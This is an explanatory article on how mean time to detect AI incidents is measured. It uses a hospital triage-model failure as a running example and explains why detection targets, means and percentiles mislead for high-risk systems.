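# Mean time to detect AI incidents: how it is measured and why targets for high-risk systems are hard to set

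## What time to detect measures

Mean time to detect (MTTD) is the average time between the start of an incident and its discovery by the organisation responsible for the system. Security and reliability teams have used it for years to see how long problems run before anyone starts work on them. AI governance guidance has now adopted it too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) advises organisations to set MTTD targets for their AI systems and to review them periodically. The calculation is the same for AI, but the dates it requires are harder to establish.

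Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a model to score each arriving patient for urgency. A software release breaks the link that feeds blood results to the model, and the model substitutes normal values. It still scores every patient, but very sick people now look healthier than they are.

| Date | What happens | Name of the moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 9 a.m. | The supplier installs the release | Fault introduced |
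| 3 March | The model scores a seriously ill man as routine; a nurse moves him up the queue anyway | First wrong output |
| 5 March | A woman with sepsis waits four hours and ends up in intensive care | First harm |
| 9 March | A monitoring tool emails a warning that urgent scores have dropped; nobody opens it | First alert |
| 16 March, 9 a.m. | A doctor brings some odd cases to the safety team, which concludes that the model is at fault | Recognition |
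| 17 March, 9 a.m. | The hospital switches the model off and nurses take over the scoring | Containment |
| 24 March | The supplier notifies the regulator | Report |
| 20 April | The hospital publishes an account of the failure | Disclosure |

The time to detect a single incident is the time from its onset to its detection. Detection here means recognition, which happened on 16 March. A warning in an unopened email does not count, because nobody has read it. Onset depends on which moment is chosen as the start, and people disagree about which of the first three rows that should be. Counted from the release, the hospital took 14 days, or 336 hours, to detect the incident.

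MTTD averages such times over all the incidents found in a period:

MTTD = sum of (detection − onset) ÷ number of incidents found

Rapid7 (2015), a security company, gives the same formula, prefers the answer in hours, and suggests taking the dates from the team's ticketing system. If nobody opened a ticket for an incident, the system has no dates for it and it cannot be included in the calculation.

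Suppose the hospital found two more AI failures that month. The model that prioritizes scans crashed at 2 a.m., which delayed a stroke patient's care, and the night staff noticed at 3 a.m., so detection took one hour. A dosing tool began recommending ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner at 10 a.m. At 3 p.m., a patient who had taken the drug for years noticed the dose on the box, did not take the tablets and phoned the ward, so detection took five hours. The three detection times total 336 + 1 + 5 = 342 hours, so the MTTD is 342 ÷ 3 = 114 hours, or just under five days. A fourth failure that nobody has noticed would change neither the total nor the divisor.

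### Measures that sound similar

The later rows of the table show other measures with easily confused names. Rapid7's glossary defines mean time to respond as how fast a team resolves an issue, and mean time to contain as the time it takes to stop an active threat from spreading. TechTarget's *mean time to detect (MTTD)*, a definition page for IT staff, expands MTTR as mean time to repair or restore, which runs from detection to the fix. The hospital contained its fault one day after recognising it, and if the supplier delivered a corrected release on 23 March, repair took seven days. Some organisations also track mean time to identify. Rapid7 notes that this may be a synonym for MTTD or may refer more narrowly to the point when somebody decides that odd behaviour is worth investigating.

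The starting point of each measure also needs checking. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, by the Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), defines time to mitigate as running from onset, so it includes the time to detect. By this definition, the hospital took 15 days to mitigate the triage fault, but nobody knew about the fault for the first 14. A manager who sees only the 15-day figure might conclude that the repair crew is slow.

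Disclosure comes later still. Privacy teams, who deal with leaks of personal data, already track it separately. IAPP's *From incident to discovery to breach notification average timeframes* uses three anchor points: when the incident happened, when the organisation became aware of it, and when it sent the first notifications. The separation matters for AI because outsiders often learn of a failure only from the public account. A journalist who counts from the release to the hospital's statement of 20 April gets 49 days, but the hospital knew about the failure for the last 35 of them.

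### A measure made for outages and break-ins

Mean time to detect (MTTD) comes from computer security and from reliability engineering, which aims to keep machines and services running. Security teams found it useful because an undetected intruder can keep stealing. They also wanted figures that organisations could compare. For the Center for Internet Security's *The CIS Security Metrics* (2009), one hundred industry experts agreed on twenty standard metrics covering six business functions, including incident management.

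Security reports often give a related figure called dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside a network before the defenders find out. For a break-in, this is much the same as time to detect, though firms tend to publish the median, whereas MTTD is a mean. Mandiant (2026), which investigates break-ins for its clients, put the global median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in the previous reporting period. It attributes the rise to a subset of attackers who stay hidden for longer, often in devices at the edge of the network that lack the usual monitoring data, so even in security the measure depends on which parts of a network defenders can monitor.

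Mean time to detect works best for an outage. When a service stops answering, the servers log timestamped errors, customers complain within minutes, and engineers can usually agree afterwards on when the trouble began. In TechTarget's worked example, one problem is found after 15 minutes and another after 406. Some failures of AI services are similar. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves large language models. In 115 of them, about 74 per cent, automated checks raised an alert before any customer reported a problem. The incidents were mainly server errors, which make the start of an incident easy to see.

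The triage model returned no errors. It answered every request on time with a score in the normal range, so a tool that watches for crashes and delays would have shown no problem throughout the fortnight. Someone had to compare the scores with the patients to see the failure. The logs also show no obvious start date, except for a release that looked like any other. Many of the AI failures that worry regulators resemble this case more than the crashed scan queue, and for these the usual formula needs inputs that ordinary IT monitoring was not built to supply.

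### What counts as an AI incident

The average also depends on which events count as AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. The main disagreement is over whether to count events that harmed no one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires harm. Its definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

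- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, which includes near misses. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions in its common reporting form.

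The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as near harm only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system broke the chain. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot senses its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

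The hospital's dosing error passes this test because only an alert patient prevented an overdose. It therefore counts as an incident in the database but only as a hazard under the OECD's definition. Excluding it raises the hospital's MTTD from just under five days to about seven, or (336 + 1) ÷ 2 = 168.5 hours, although the hospital did nothing differently.

The effect need not always run in that direction, since a near miss can go unnoticed for months, but there is reason to expect that it often will. If the safety team had caught the triage fault on 4 March, before the woman with sepsis arrived, the hospital would have had no AI incident under the OECD definition and nothing to enter in the average. A rule that counts only harmful events leaves out the faults a team caught soonest, so a hospital that gets better at early detection may find its best results missing from its statistics. This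 hardly matters for the definition's original purpose, which was to help governments report and compare harms, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses the definition to measure detection.

It is hard to tell how many records would be excluded by counting only confirmed harm. In one set of labels on the AI Incident Database website, 41 incidents are labelled "harm caused", 15 are near misses and 44 are unclear. Counting only confirmed harm would exclude more than half of these incidents, most of them events whose outcome the coders could not establish.

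Both definitions leave out general weaknesses that have not yet led to any event. The database has a separate category for these, the "issue", which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* after a backlog of submissions that did not fit the definition of an incident had built up. In the current guide, Atherton and McGregor define an issue as an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Taken literally, this means that a harm already under way becomes an incident only when somebody detects it. The rule is sensible for an archive of published reports, but it means that the archive cannot show how many harms remain undetected.

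The time to detect also depends on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If the hospital treats the triage fault as one incident, the time to detect is 14 days. If it treats each wrongly scored patient as an incident, and the errors were spread evenly over the 14 days, the average falls to about seven days, because the last errors happened shortly before the safety team found the fault. These incidents would also far outweigh the other two failures in the monthly figure.

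### High-risk systems and three views of the target

The recommendation to set targets matters most for high-risk systems. The term generally means AI systems whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as the triage model but not a chatbot that reads out the cafeteria menu. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, instead defines high-risk systems by a list of categories. Under either definition, a system is classified before anything goes wrong, so a high-risk system can still have a trivial incident. Sidhu and colleagues recommend more frequent, detailed and comprehensive monitoring for systems with a higher risk classification.

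There are three views on how to use mean time to detect (MTTD). The first is that organisations should set a target for each system in proportion to its risk and treat a missed target as a reason to act. A more sceptical view is that the mean is a poor measure of performance, because a few very long incidents can dominate it and it excludes incidents that nobody detects. The third is that the law should set no limit on detection time and should instead regulate what happens once the provider knows of an incident, with reporting deadlines that run from that moment.

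People who hold these views disagree partly about facts, including whether anyone can say when an AI incident began, how many incidents are never found, and how fast a monitor can react without overwhelming staff with false alarms or acting before there is evidence that an output was wrong. A target of, say, 48 hours also assumes that somebody is watching the part of the system that fails. Nobody at the hospital was watching that part for two weeks in March.

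## The case for setting a detection target

A faulty AI system keeps doing harm at its usual working pace until somebody notices. Suppose the hospital's emergency department sees 150 patients a day. Between the release on 2 March and the safety team's finding on 16 March, the triage model scored about 2,100 patients without their real blood results. If the team had found the fault after two days, the model would have scored 300 patients this way, and the woman with sepsis, who arrived on 5 March, would not have been one of them. A faster repair would have helped far less, because the hospital needed only one day to switch the model off once it knew about the fault.

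The number of people affected between onset and detection is the exposure, and it grows in step with the time to detect:

exposure = people affected per day × days to detect

The hospital can do little about the first factor, since patients keep arriving. It can reduce the second by spending money on monitoring. But monitoring takes staff time every week and usually finds nothing, so it is easy to cut. A target makes the effect of such a cut visible.

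Suppose a doctor checks a sample of the model's scores once a month against what later happened to the patients. Even if the check catches every fault, a fault that starts on a random day will go undetected for 15 days on average, and for up to 30. If the hospital's board sets a target mean of three days, it is clear that a monthly check will not meet it. The hospital has to run the check at least every six days, or pay for an automated monitor and for someone to read its alerts.

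Setting a target also means deciding in advance what counts as too slow. Without one, the hospital would have to decide after the event whether a fortnight was acceptable, and the people best placed to answer would be those who ran the monitoring. Under a three-day target, the triage fault would count as detected 11 days late, and somebody would have to explain why the warning of 9 March went unread. The target does not have to be exactly right, since two days or five would have led to the same questions about the monthly check and the unopened email.

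### Targets in proportion to risk

Sidhu and colleagues make targets part of a wider set of monitoring guidelines, which they presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Besides setting targets in proportion to the objectives and risks of each system, and reviewing them periodically, organisations should:

- use automated monitors that flag shifts in the data, unusual patterns of use and departures from expected behaviour, and that pass alerts on quickly;
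- decide in advance what follows a missed target, such as an external audit;
- keep trying to shorten detection even for harms without a clear onset, which may take longer to find.

The last item covers harms that are intangible, spread over many people or slow to develop. For example, junior doctors who rely on the triage model for years may get worse at judging urgency themselves. No release or crash marks the start of that harm, so a hospital that used its outage target for such harms would always miss the target.

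Much of the proposal's strength comes from the external audit, because it brings in people who did not design the monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues do not say how far an organisation must exceed its target detection time before it calls the auditors, or whether one slowly detected incident is enough. They also want organisations to write down how many false alarms and missed incidents they will tolerate, and to recalibrate their alert thresholds at set intervals and after major changes such as a model update. Otherwise a team could meet its detection target with a monitor that goes off constantly.

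Sidhu and colleagues give no MTTD figure for any kind of system. Their advice on targets also has weaker support than their advice on continuous monitoring in proportion to risk. They cite two research papers and a think-tank report for the targets, and international standards, a US government framework and the AI Act for the monitoring. They describe all their recommendations as a starting point.

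An organisation that follows the advice therefore has to find its own number. One way is to work backwards from the exposure it could accept:

target = acceptable exposure ÷ people affected per day

If the hospital decides that a broken triage model should score no more than 50 of its 150 daily patients before someone notices, the target is a third of a day, or eight hours. If the scan model handles 40 scans a day and the hospital would accept five in the wrong order, the target is three hours. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to choose the 50 and the five, and a hospital board may be reluctant to endorse either number. Each target is also a limit for a single incident, whereas MTTD is an average, so the hospital could meet an eight-hour MTTD even if one fault went undetected for days.

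### Recording uncertain dates

A detection target can't be checked without dates. The incident report template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has required fields for when the incident started, was detected and ended. The person filling in the form marks each date as known, estimated or unknown.

Suppose a September audit at the hospital finds a second problem with the triage model: it scores patients who speak through an interpreter too low, and has probably done so since the spring. The table shows how the hospital might report this problem and the March fault if the supplier delivered the corrected release on 23 March.

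| Field | What the form asks for | March fault | Interpreter problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | When the incident first occurred | 2 March (known) | April (estimated) |
| Detection date | When someone first detected it | 16 March (known) | 10 September (known) |
| End date | When the system returned to normal functioning | 23 March (known) | Unknown |

The hospital can supply the missing end date later, because the template allows follow-up and final reports. The European Commission's reporting template has the same three dates, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission does not formally define them. The Commission's end date could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues' wording makes the end date clear but leaves some doubt about the start date, since an incident could "first occur" with the release, the first wrong score or the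 first injury.

The labels would let a regulator calculate MTTD with and without the estimated dates. For the hospital's two faults, MTTD is 14 days using only the known dates and about three months with the estimates included, because the interpreter problem went unnoticed for roughly five months. A regulator who saw only the 14-day figure would conclude that the hospital finds its faults within a fortnight. Requiring exact dates would be worse, because staff would have to leave the start of the interpreter problem blank or invent a date. For harms like this, Sidhu and colleagues advise organisations to record whatever signs of harm they can date and to note that the timing is imprecise.

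### What AI developers disclose

Sidhu and colleagues also read the public safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They noted which practices each developer describes, including channels for reporting problems, payments to outsiders who find flaws, and monitoring of users and model outputs. Six developers explicitly describe output monitoring, while the other five make commitments that are ambiguous or lack operational detail. About half describe a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents.

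The survey's summaries give no detection time for any of the 11, either as a target or a result. A few describe related practices. xAI describes real-time monitoring with alerts when a measurement crosses a threshold, Amazon has round-the-clock security centres, and NVIDIA outlines ways to shorten how long a hazard lasts. But "real-time" only describes how fast the monitor runs, not how soon someone reads its alerts. The hospital's monitoring tool may also have been fast, but its email sat unopened for a week.

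This is weak evidence that developers have no targets. The survey had no category for detection times, so it could have missed a figure in one of the frameworks, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that public frameworks do not show everything developers do internally. Still, the finding suggests that a developer looking for a figure to copy will not easily find one among its competitors.

### Where the metric already works

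The Microsoft engineers' study of 156 serious incidents is an example of measuring detection in good conditions. Ranganathan and colleagues took timestamps from Microsoft's incident management system and checked their entries with the engineers involved. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. The study covers 129 incidents at level 2 and 27 at level 2.5, an internal rating for incidents that have the same impact as level 2 but can wait for business hours. About 60 per cent of the incidents came from the inference engine, the software that runs the model, mostly because requests timed out or the engine ran out of resources.

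The engineers defined three measures. Time to detect and time to mitigate both run from onset, while time to diagnose runs from detection to diagnosis. With all three, a team can work out how long detection, diagnosis and mitigation each took.

Some of the delays came from the alerts. An endpoint, the address at which customers reach a model, may receive so little traffic that its errors never trip a fixed threshold. Other alerts had the wrong settings. The team introduced thresholds that adapt to traffic and improved its alerting, and Ranganathan and colleagues report that detection and mitigation both became faster. They publish no detection times, so the size of the improvement in detection is unknown. They report that a quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025 and longer than about 49 hours in May, a rise they attribute to manual repairs. Time to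 mitigate includes time to detect, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether detection improved.

Faster detection would not always have helped. In 75 of the 156 incidents, the engineers took no action or only watched the system, typically because the fault was temporary or the system recovered by itself.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The study's breakdown of error codes accounts for all 156 incidents, so each produced an error that a machine could recognise and time. The triage fault produced none, so it would not have entered this dataset. Even with error codes, automated checks missed about a quarter of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite another study, of generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A team that runs such a service can set a detection target measured in hours and check it every month,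 as long as it also counts the incidents that customers find first.

### How long break-ins go unnoticed

Computer security has a longer record. Mandiant has published its figures annually for 17 years, and IBM's yearly report on data breaches is in its 21st edition, so a company can compare its detection times with those of other organizations. Both show that detection slowed in the latest year.

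The median of 14 days in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers very different kinds of intruder. The median was 122 days in espionage cases and in cases where North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs under false pretences. Both groups want to stay hidden. Ransomware gangs eventually want their victims to know, and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers. A short detection time in such a case is weak evidence of good monitoring.

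Victims became better at finding intruders themselves in 2025, when they were the first to find evidence in 52 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43 per cent the year before. The median time to detection still rose, probably because more of the cases involved patient attackers. An organisation could likewise improve its monitoring and miss its detection target in the same year.

Some start dates also cannot be recovered. Break-ins that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, but a standard policy is to keep logs for 90 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations with such a policy cannot see how the attacker got in. They would have to mark the start date as estimated or unknown.

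IBM's figures are much higher. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed a study by the research firm Ponemon Institute of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the mean time to identify a breach as 183 days, with another 64 to contain it. The total rose to 247 days, the first increase after five years of improvement, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

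Mandiant's figure of 14 days and IBM's of 183 differ partly because Mandiant reports a median and IBM a mean. The two also study different organisations and use different methods. A security manager who wanted a target slightly better than the industry's record could therefore justify either ten days or 170.

IBM's report also found that breaches identified and contained in under 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, while longer ones cost $5.65 million. Some of that $1.33 million difference would probably remain even if the victims had noticed sooner, because a complicated breach is likely both to take longer and to cost more. SecureWorld nevertheless attributes the difference almost entirely to speed. In a separate article on the findings, IBM (2026) gives a cost of $1,100 an hour. This appears to be the average breach cost spread over time, not the added cost of one more hour of delay,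 since dividing the average of $4.99 million by the 4,392 hours in 183 days gives nearly the same number.

The evidence on whether spending helps is similar. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that organisations that used AI and automation throughout their security work closed breaches about two months faster than organisations that used none, and paid nearly $2 million less. Supporters of targets would expect this result if spending on monitoring helps organisations deal with breaches faster, but it would also appear if well-run companies both buy more tools and handle breaches better. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

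### Published targets for AI incidents

Some companies that sell security or hosting services publish detection targets for AI incidents. PurpleSec's *AI Incident Response* sets a target of under 15 minutes for incidents at the top two of four severity levels. Serverion's *Incident Response for AI* sets a target of 30 minutes to four hours, and its upper limit is 16 times PurpleSec's.

Neither company shows how it arrived at its figure. PurpleSec argues that AI failures multiply quickly, which is a reason to hurry but does not explain why the limit is 15 minutes. Serverion attributes its range to "leading security teams" without naming them. Security teams take far longer than either figure to detect human intruders. Half of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated lasted at least 14 days, 84 times Serverion's upper limit, although companies tend to call in investigators for their worst cases.

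The two companies were thinking mainly of attacks. PurpleSec measures detection time from the "attack timestamp" to the first alert. The triage fault had no attacker, and the first alert was the email that nobody opened. By this definition, the hospital detected its fault on 9 March, a week before anyone there knew about it.

At the hospital's rate of 150 patients a day, a 15-minute target would allow the broken model to score one or two patients before someone noticed. A four-hour target would allow 25, and a 48-hour target 300.

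## The case against judging performance by the mean

An organisation that sets a detection target, whether 15 minutes or three days, has to compare it with an average over the incidents it found. Some engineers and researchers think this comparison is a very poor guide to how good the monitoring is. Most of their evidence comes from reliability engineers who run large online services. These engineers usually use mean time to resolve, another measure abbreviated to MTTR. It covers an outage from start to end, so it includes the time to detect.

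### One long incident can outweigh nineteen short ones

Suppose the hospital finds 20 AI failures in a year. It finds 19 of them after two hours each and the last after 90 days, or 2,160 hours:

MTTD = (19 × 2 + 2,160) ÷ 20 = about 110 hours

The median, the middle value when the times are sorted, is two hours. No failure took close to the mean of 110 hours to find. A board member who saw only the mean would think the team typically needs four or five days to notice a failure, and might pay for faster monitors everywhere. The money would be better spent on finding out why one failure went unnoticed for three months.

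An average like this also varies from month to month by chance. Suppose each failure has a one in 20 chance of taking 90 days to find and otherwise takes two hours, and three failures enter the hospital's figures each month. In about 86 per cent of months, all three take two hours, so the MTTD is two hours. In the other months, at least one takes 90 days, and the MTTD is 721 hours or more. With a three-day target, the hospital passes in about six months out of seven and has an MTTD at least ten times the target in the rest, although its monitoring never changes.

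Ordinary software incidents have the same lopsided pattern. The Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, collects public accounts of software failures, from status pages to full investigations. In 2021 it held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that 53 per cent of the incidents were resolved for outside users within two hours. The database had grown to almost 10,000 incidents when its founder, Nash (2022), plotted durations for individual companies in *Rethinking Reliability*. Each plot had a cluster of short incidents and a long tail. The tail included a 116-hour incident in which the company Wistia was updating some logs and was not very worried.

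Nash also compared duration with severity in about 7,000 incidents from status pages and found no correlation, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. Verica, the company behind the database, concluded from these results that it was time to retire MTTR.

Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests that anyone who still uses the average check whether most of the past year's downtime came from many short incidents or a few long ones. If it came from a few long ones, the durations may follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are common enough that a sample's average can be far from the true average. The check cannot distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. But it does show when to distrust the mean, as in the hospital's year of 20 failures, where one failure accounts for 98 per cent of the undetected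 hours.

### Davidovič's simulation

In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested whether the mean would reveal a known improvement. He used incidents from Google and the status pages of other, unnamed companies. He split a company's incidents at random into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10 per cent to simulate a tool that always worked, and compared the two means. He repeated this many times with new random groups.

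Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the size of the three datasets, and Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the dataset | 798 | 350 | 2,186 |
| Of these, in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Simulations in which MTTR got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of seeing an improvement of at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

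A manager at Company B who bought the tool and then checked the average would therefore have had a 40 per cent chance of concluding that it had made things worse. Davidovič also found that MTTR often appeared to improve when nothing had changed.

A 10 per cent improvement often fails to show up in the mean because incident durations vary so widely. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a later analysis that partly disagrees with Davidovič, fits a log-normal distribution to Company B's incidents, with a median of about 70 minutes and a mean of about 153. A 10 per cent improvement therefore saves about 15 minutes on average. But Davidovič's groups held only about 50 to 300 incidents each. With 51 incidents in each group, or half of Company B's total for 2019, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of about 56 minutes, nearly four times the improvement.

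Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the average got worse about a third of the time. Nash's later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, describes one company with thousands of incidents where the simulation came much closer to the true 10 per cent, though it was still sometimes wrong. Nash notes that a company can only get that much data by having that many incidents.

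People still use MTTR despite these results. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast recorded at a conference of reliability engineers, the guests complain that a keynote speaker had just brought it back. Byrum still sends executives a link to Davidovič's paper, though he doubts many have time to read it.

### What carries over to AI

Davidovič and Nash both measured the time to resolve outages, not the time to detect AI incidents, so their results are only indirect evidence about detection. The problem they found is worse when times vary more widely and there are fewer incidents. Compared with outages, AI incidents are probably fewer, and their detection times probably vary more.

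The hospital's three detection times in March ranged from 1 to 336 hours. Customers usually complain about an outage, which limits how long it can go unnoticed, but a fault like the one in the triage model has no similar limit. The hospital also has fewer incidents to average. At three a month, it would have 36 in a year, about a third of Company B's total for 2019. The Microsoft platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied had 156 serious incidents in three months, but few providers of high-risk systems will have nearly that many.

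An average over AI incidents also mixes very different events. A 2017 note on the Kitchen Soap engineering blog post *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)* rejects any averaging of incident times because incidents are not comparable. According to Dark Reading, MTTR began in manufacturing as the average time to repair a physical part that wore out in fairly predictable ways. The hospital's crashed scan queue is a little like such a part, since it may crash again in the same way and the night staff will notice again, but the triage fault happened once, for reasons the hospital has since removed.

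Nash's finding on severity applies less well to AI incidents. The triage fault exposed more people every day it continued, whereas Wistia's log update harmed nobody however long it took. Comparing different systems by duration is still risky, because the dosing error lasted only five hours and could have killed someone.

Nash also calls duration data "fuzzy on both ends", because somebody has to decide when each incident started and stopped. This is a minor problem for outages but a much larger one for failures like the triage fault.

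### Incidents that nobody has found yet

Detection times would pose a further problem even if the record of outages were perfect. A company can't know about an incident it has not yet detected, whereas it does know about an outage it has not yet fixed.

Suppose the hospital has ten AI incidents in a year. It finds eight of them after six hours each and does not notice the other two. Its MTTD is six hours. The hospital then introduces an audit, which finds the two missing incidents 300 days, or 7,200 hours, after they began:

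MTTD = (8 × 6 + 2 × 7,200) ÷ 10 = about 1,445 hours

The hospital's monitoring has improved because the audit can catch faults that its other monitors miss, but its MTTD is now 240 times higher. If the hospital had cancelled the audit, it could have kept reporting an MTTD of six hours.

Statisticians call this problem right truncation. An incident enters the data only if someone detects it before the data cutoff. A fault that began on 1 January can appear in that year's figures even if the hospital took 11 months to find it, but one that began on 1 December can appear only if the hospital found it within 30 days. The most recent incidents in any report are therefore those that were found quickly, which makes detection seem to have become faster lately even if it has not.

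More incidents would not solve this. If the hospital had 10,000 incidents instead of ten and still missed a fifth of them, it would report a very precise MTTD of six hours that still left out the missed incidents.

### How to meet a target without detecting anything sooner

The people who run the monitoring usually also fill in the dates and decide what to record. If their bonuses depend on MTTD, they can lower it in several ways that don't help patients. The hospital's MTTD for March was 114 hours, from three incidents that took 336, 1 and 5 hours to detect.

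| What the hospital does | Calculation | New MTTD |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the triage fault at the first alert, on 9 March, instead of the release | (168 + 1 + 5) ÷ 3 | 58 hours |
| Files the triage fault as a data problem instead of an AI incident | (1 + 5) ÷ 2 | 3 hours |
| Also records 30 brief crashes, each found within six minutes | (342 + 3) ÷ 33 | About 10 hours |

None of these requires an obvious lie. The release of 2 March looked routine, so a manager could sincerely argue that the trouble began when the scores dropped. Coralogix's *What Is MTTR?* lists starting the clock late among common mistakes in measuring repair times, because starting at the alert leaves out the delay before it. That delay is what the hospital wants MTTD to measure.

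Staff can also manipulate the other end of the interval. Rootly, which sells incident-response software, warns that engineers with a target for acknowledging alerts will acknowledge them quickly without necessarily dealing with the problem. If the hospital counted an acknowledged alert as detection, someone could have shortened the recorded detection time by a week just by clicking on the email of 9 March.

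Blameless adds that staff may misreport data when jobs or bonuses depend on a figure, and may avoid raising problems that would make it worse. De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the software company Datadog, likewise warn of perverse incentives when managers judge reliability by averages over rare events. These warnings come from experienced people, but none includes a count of how often such manipulation happens. The risk is still plausible, because the dates are uncertain enough that an outsider would struggle to prove cheating.

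A regulator could close some of these gaps with fixed rules for what counts as an incident and when it begins. The incentive to avoid audits would be harder to remove. One way is to report incidents found by audits separately from those found by routine monitoring, so that the hospital gets credit for auditing.

### Medians, percentiles and thresholds

The simplest response to skew is to report the median. In the year with 20 failures, the median is two hours, which describes the usual case well, and it would still be two hours however long the slowest detection had taken.

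The slowest detection matters most to patients. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains why with the inspection paradox. A long outage affects more people than a short one, so the average affected person experiences a longer outage than the average outage. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a service whose median recovery time is 30 minutes and whose slowest 1 per cent of recoveries take at least ten hours. The mean recovery time is just over an hour, but the average affected customer encounters an outage that lasts around six hours in total. By Brooker's formula, about three of those hours remain when the customer encounters it.

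The same calculation works for detection. If every failure affects people at the same rate, the time to detect for the average affected person is

sum of (time to detect)² ÷ sum of times to detect

For the hospital's 20 failures, this is (19 × 2² + 2,160²) ÷ 2,198, or about 2,123 hours. Affected patients therefore experienced a failure lasting 88 days on average, while the median failure lasted two hours. For this reason, Brooker objects to trimmed averages, which discard the longest cases before averaging.

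Nash objects that a few long incidents distort the mean, while Brooker objects that it gives those incidents too little weight. Both can be right, because they have different questions in mind. The mean overstates how long a team usually takes to detect an incident, but it is more useful as a measure of total harm, since exposure grows with the total delay. But a hospital that wants to know how many patients its failures affected can count those patients, which also accounts for some systems handling more patients than others.

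High percentiles are meant to capture the slow cases that the median does not reflect. The 95th percentile is the time within which an organisation finds 95 per cent of its incidents. With only 20 incidents, the result depends on how the software calculates it. Three common methods give 2, 110 and 2,052 hours for the hospital's figures, because the 95 per cent mark falls at the gap between the 19th value and the 20th. Davidovič found that neither the median nor the 95th percentile reliably showed the improvement he simulated.

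Thresholds avoid this difficulty. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target for MTTR of under 30 minutes, along with other targets. Staff should mitigate more than 80 per cent of serious incidents within 30 minutes, and the number that take over an hour should fall towards zero. GitLab should also detect more than 80 per cent of serious incidents itself. A similar set of targets would suit the hospital better than MTTD alone. The board would learn that staff found 19 of 20 failures within four hours and that one took longer than a month, and it could ask about that one. It would still not learn about failures that nobody had noticed.

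### How many incidents are enough

*Measuring Incident Duration* accepts that the mean is misleading but argues that organisations should still measure durations. It examines how many incidents are needed to show a real improvement, and uses the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean. To calculate this, an analyst averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back, which reduces the effect of very long incidents. For the hospital's 20 failures, the geometric mean is 2.8 hours.

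The analysis simulates incidents from the distribution it fitted to Company B, shortens one group by a fixed percentage, and counts how often a standard statistical test detects the improvement:

| Incidents in each group | True reduction | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |

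At about 100 incidents a year, a company would need 40 years of data before a 10 per cent improvement and 40 years after it to detect the change. Alternatively, 80 companies could pool one year's incidents. Davidovič had found that the geometric mean worked with samples of more than 500, but *Measuring Incident Duration* sets a stricter standard of proof. In both accounts, large changes are easier to detect, and Davidovič gives an 80 per cent reduction as an example of one that duration could show.

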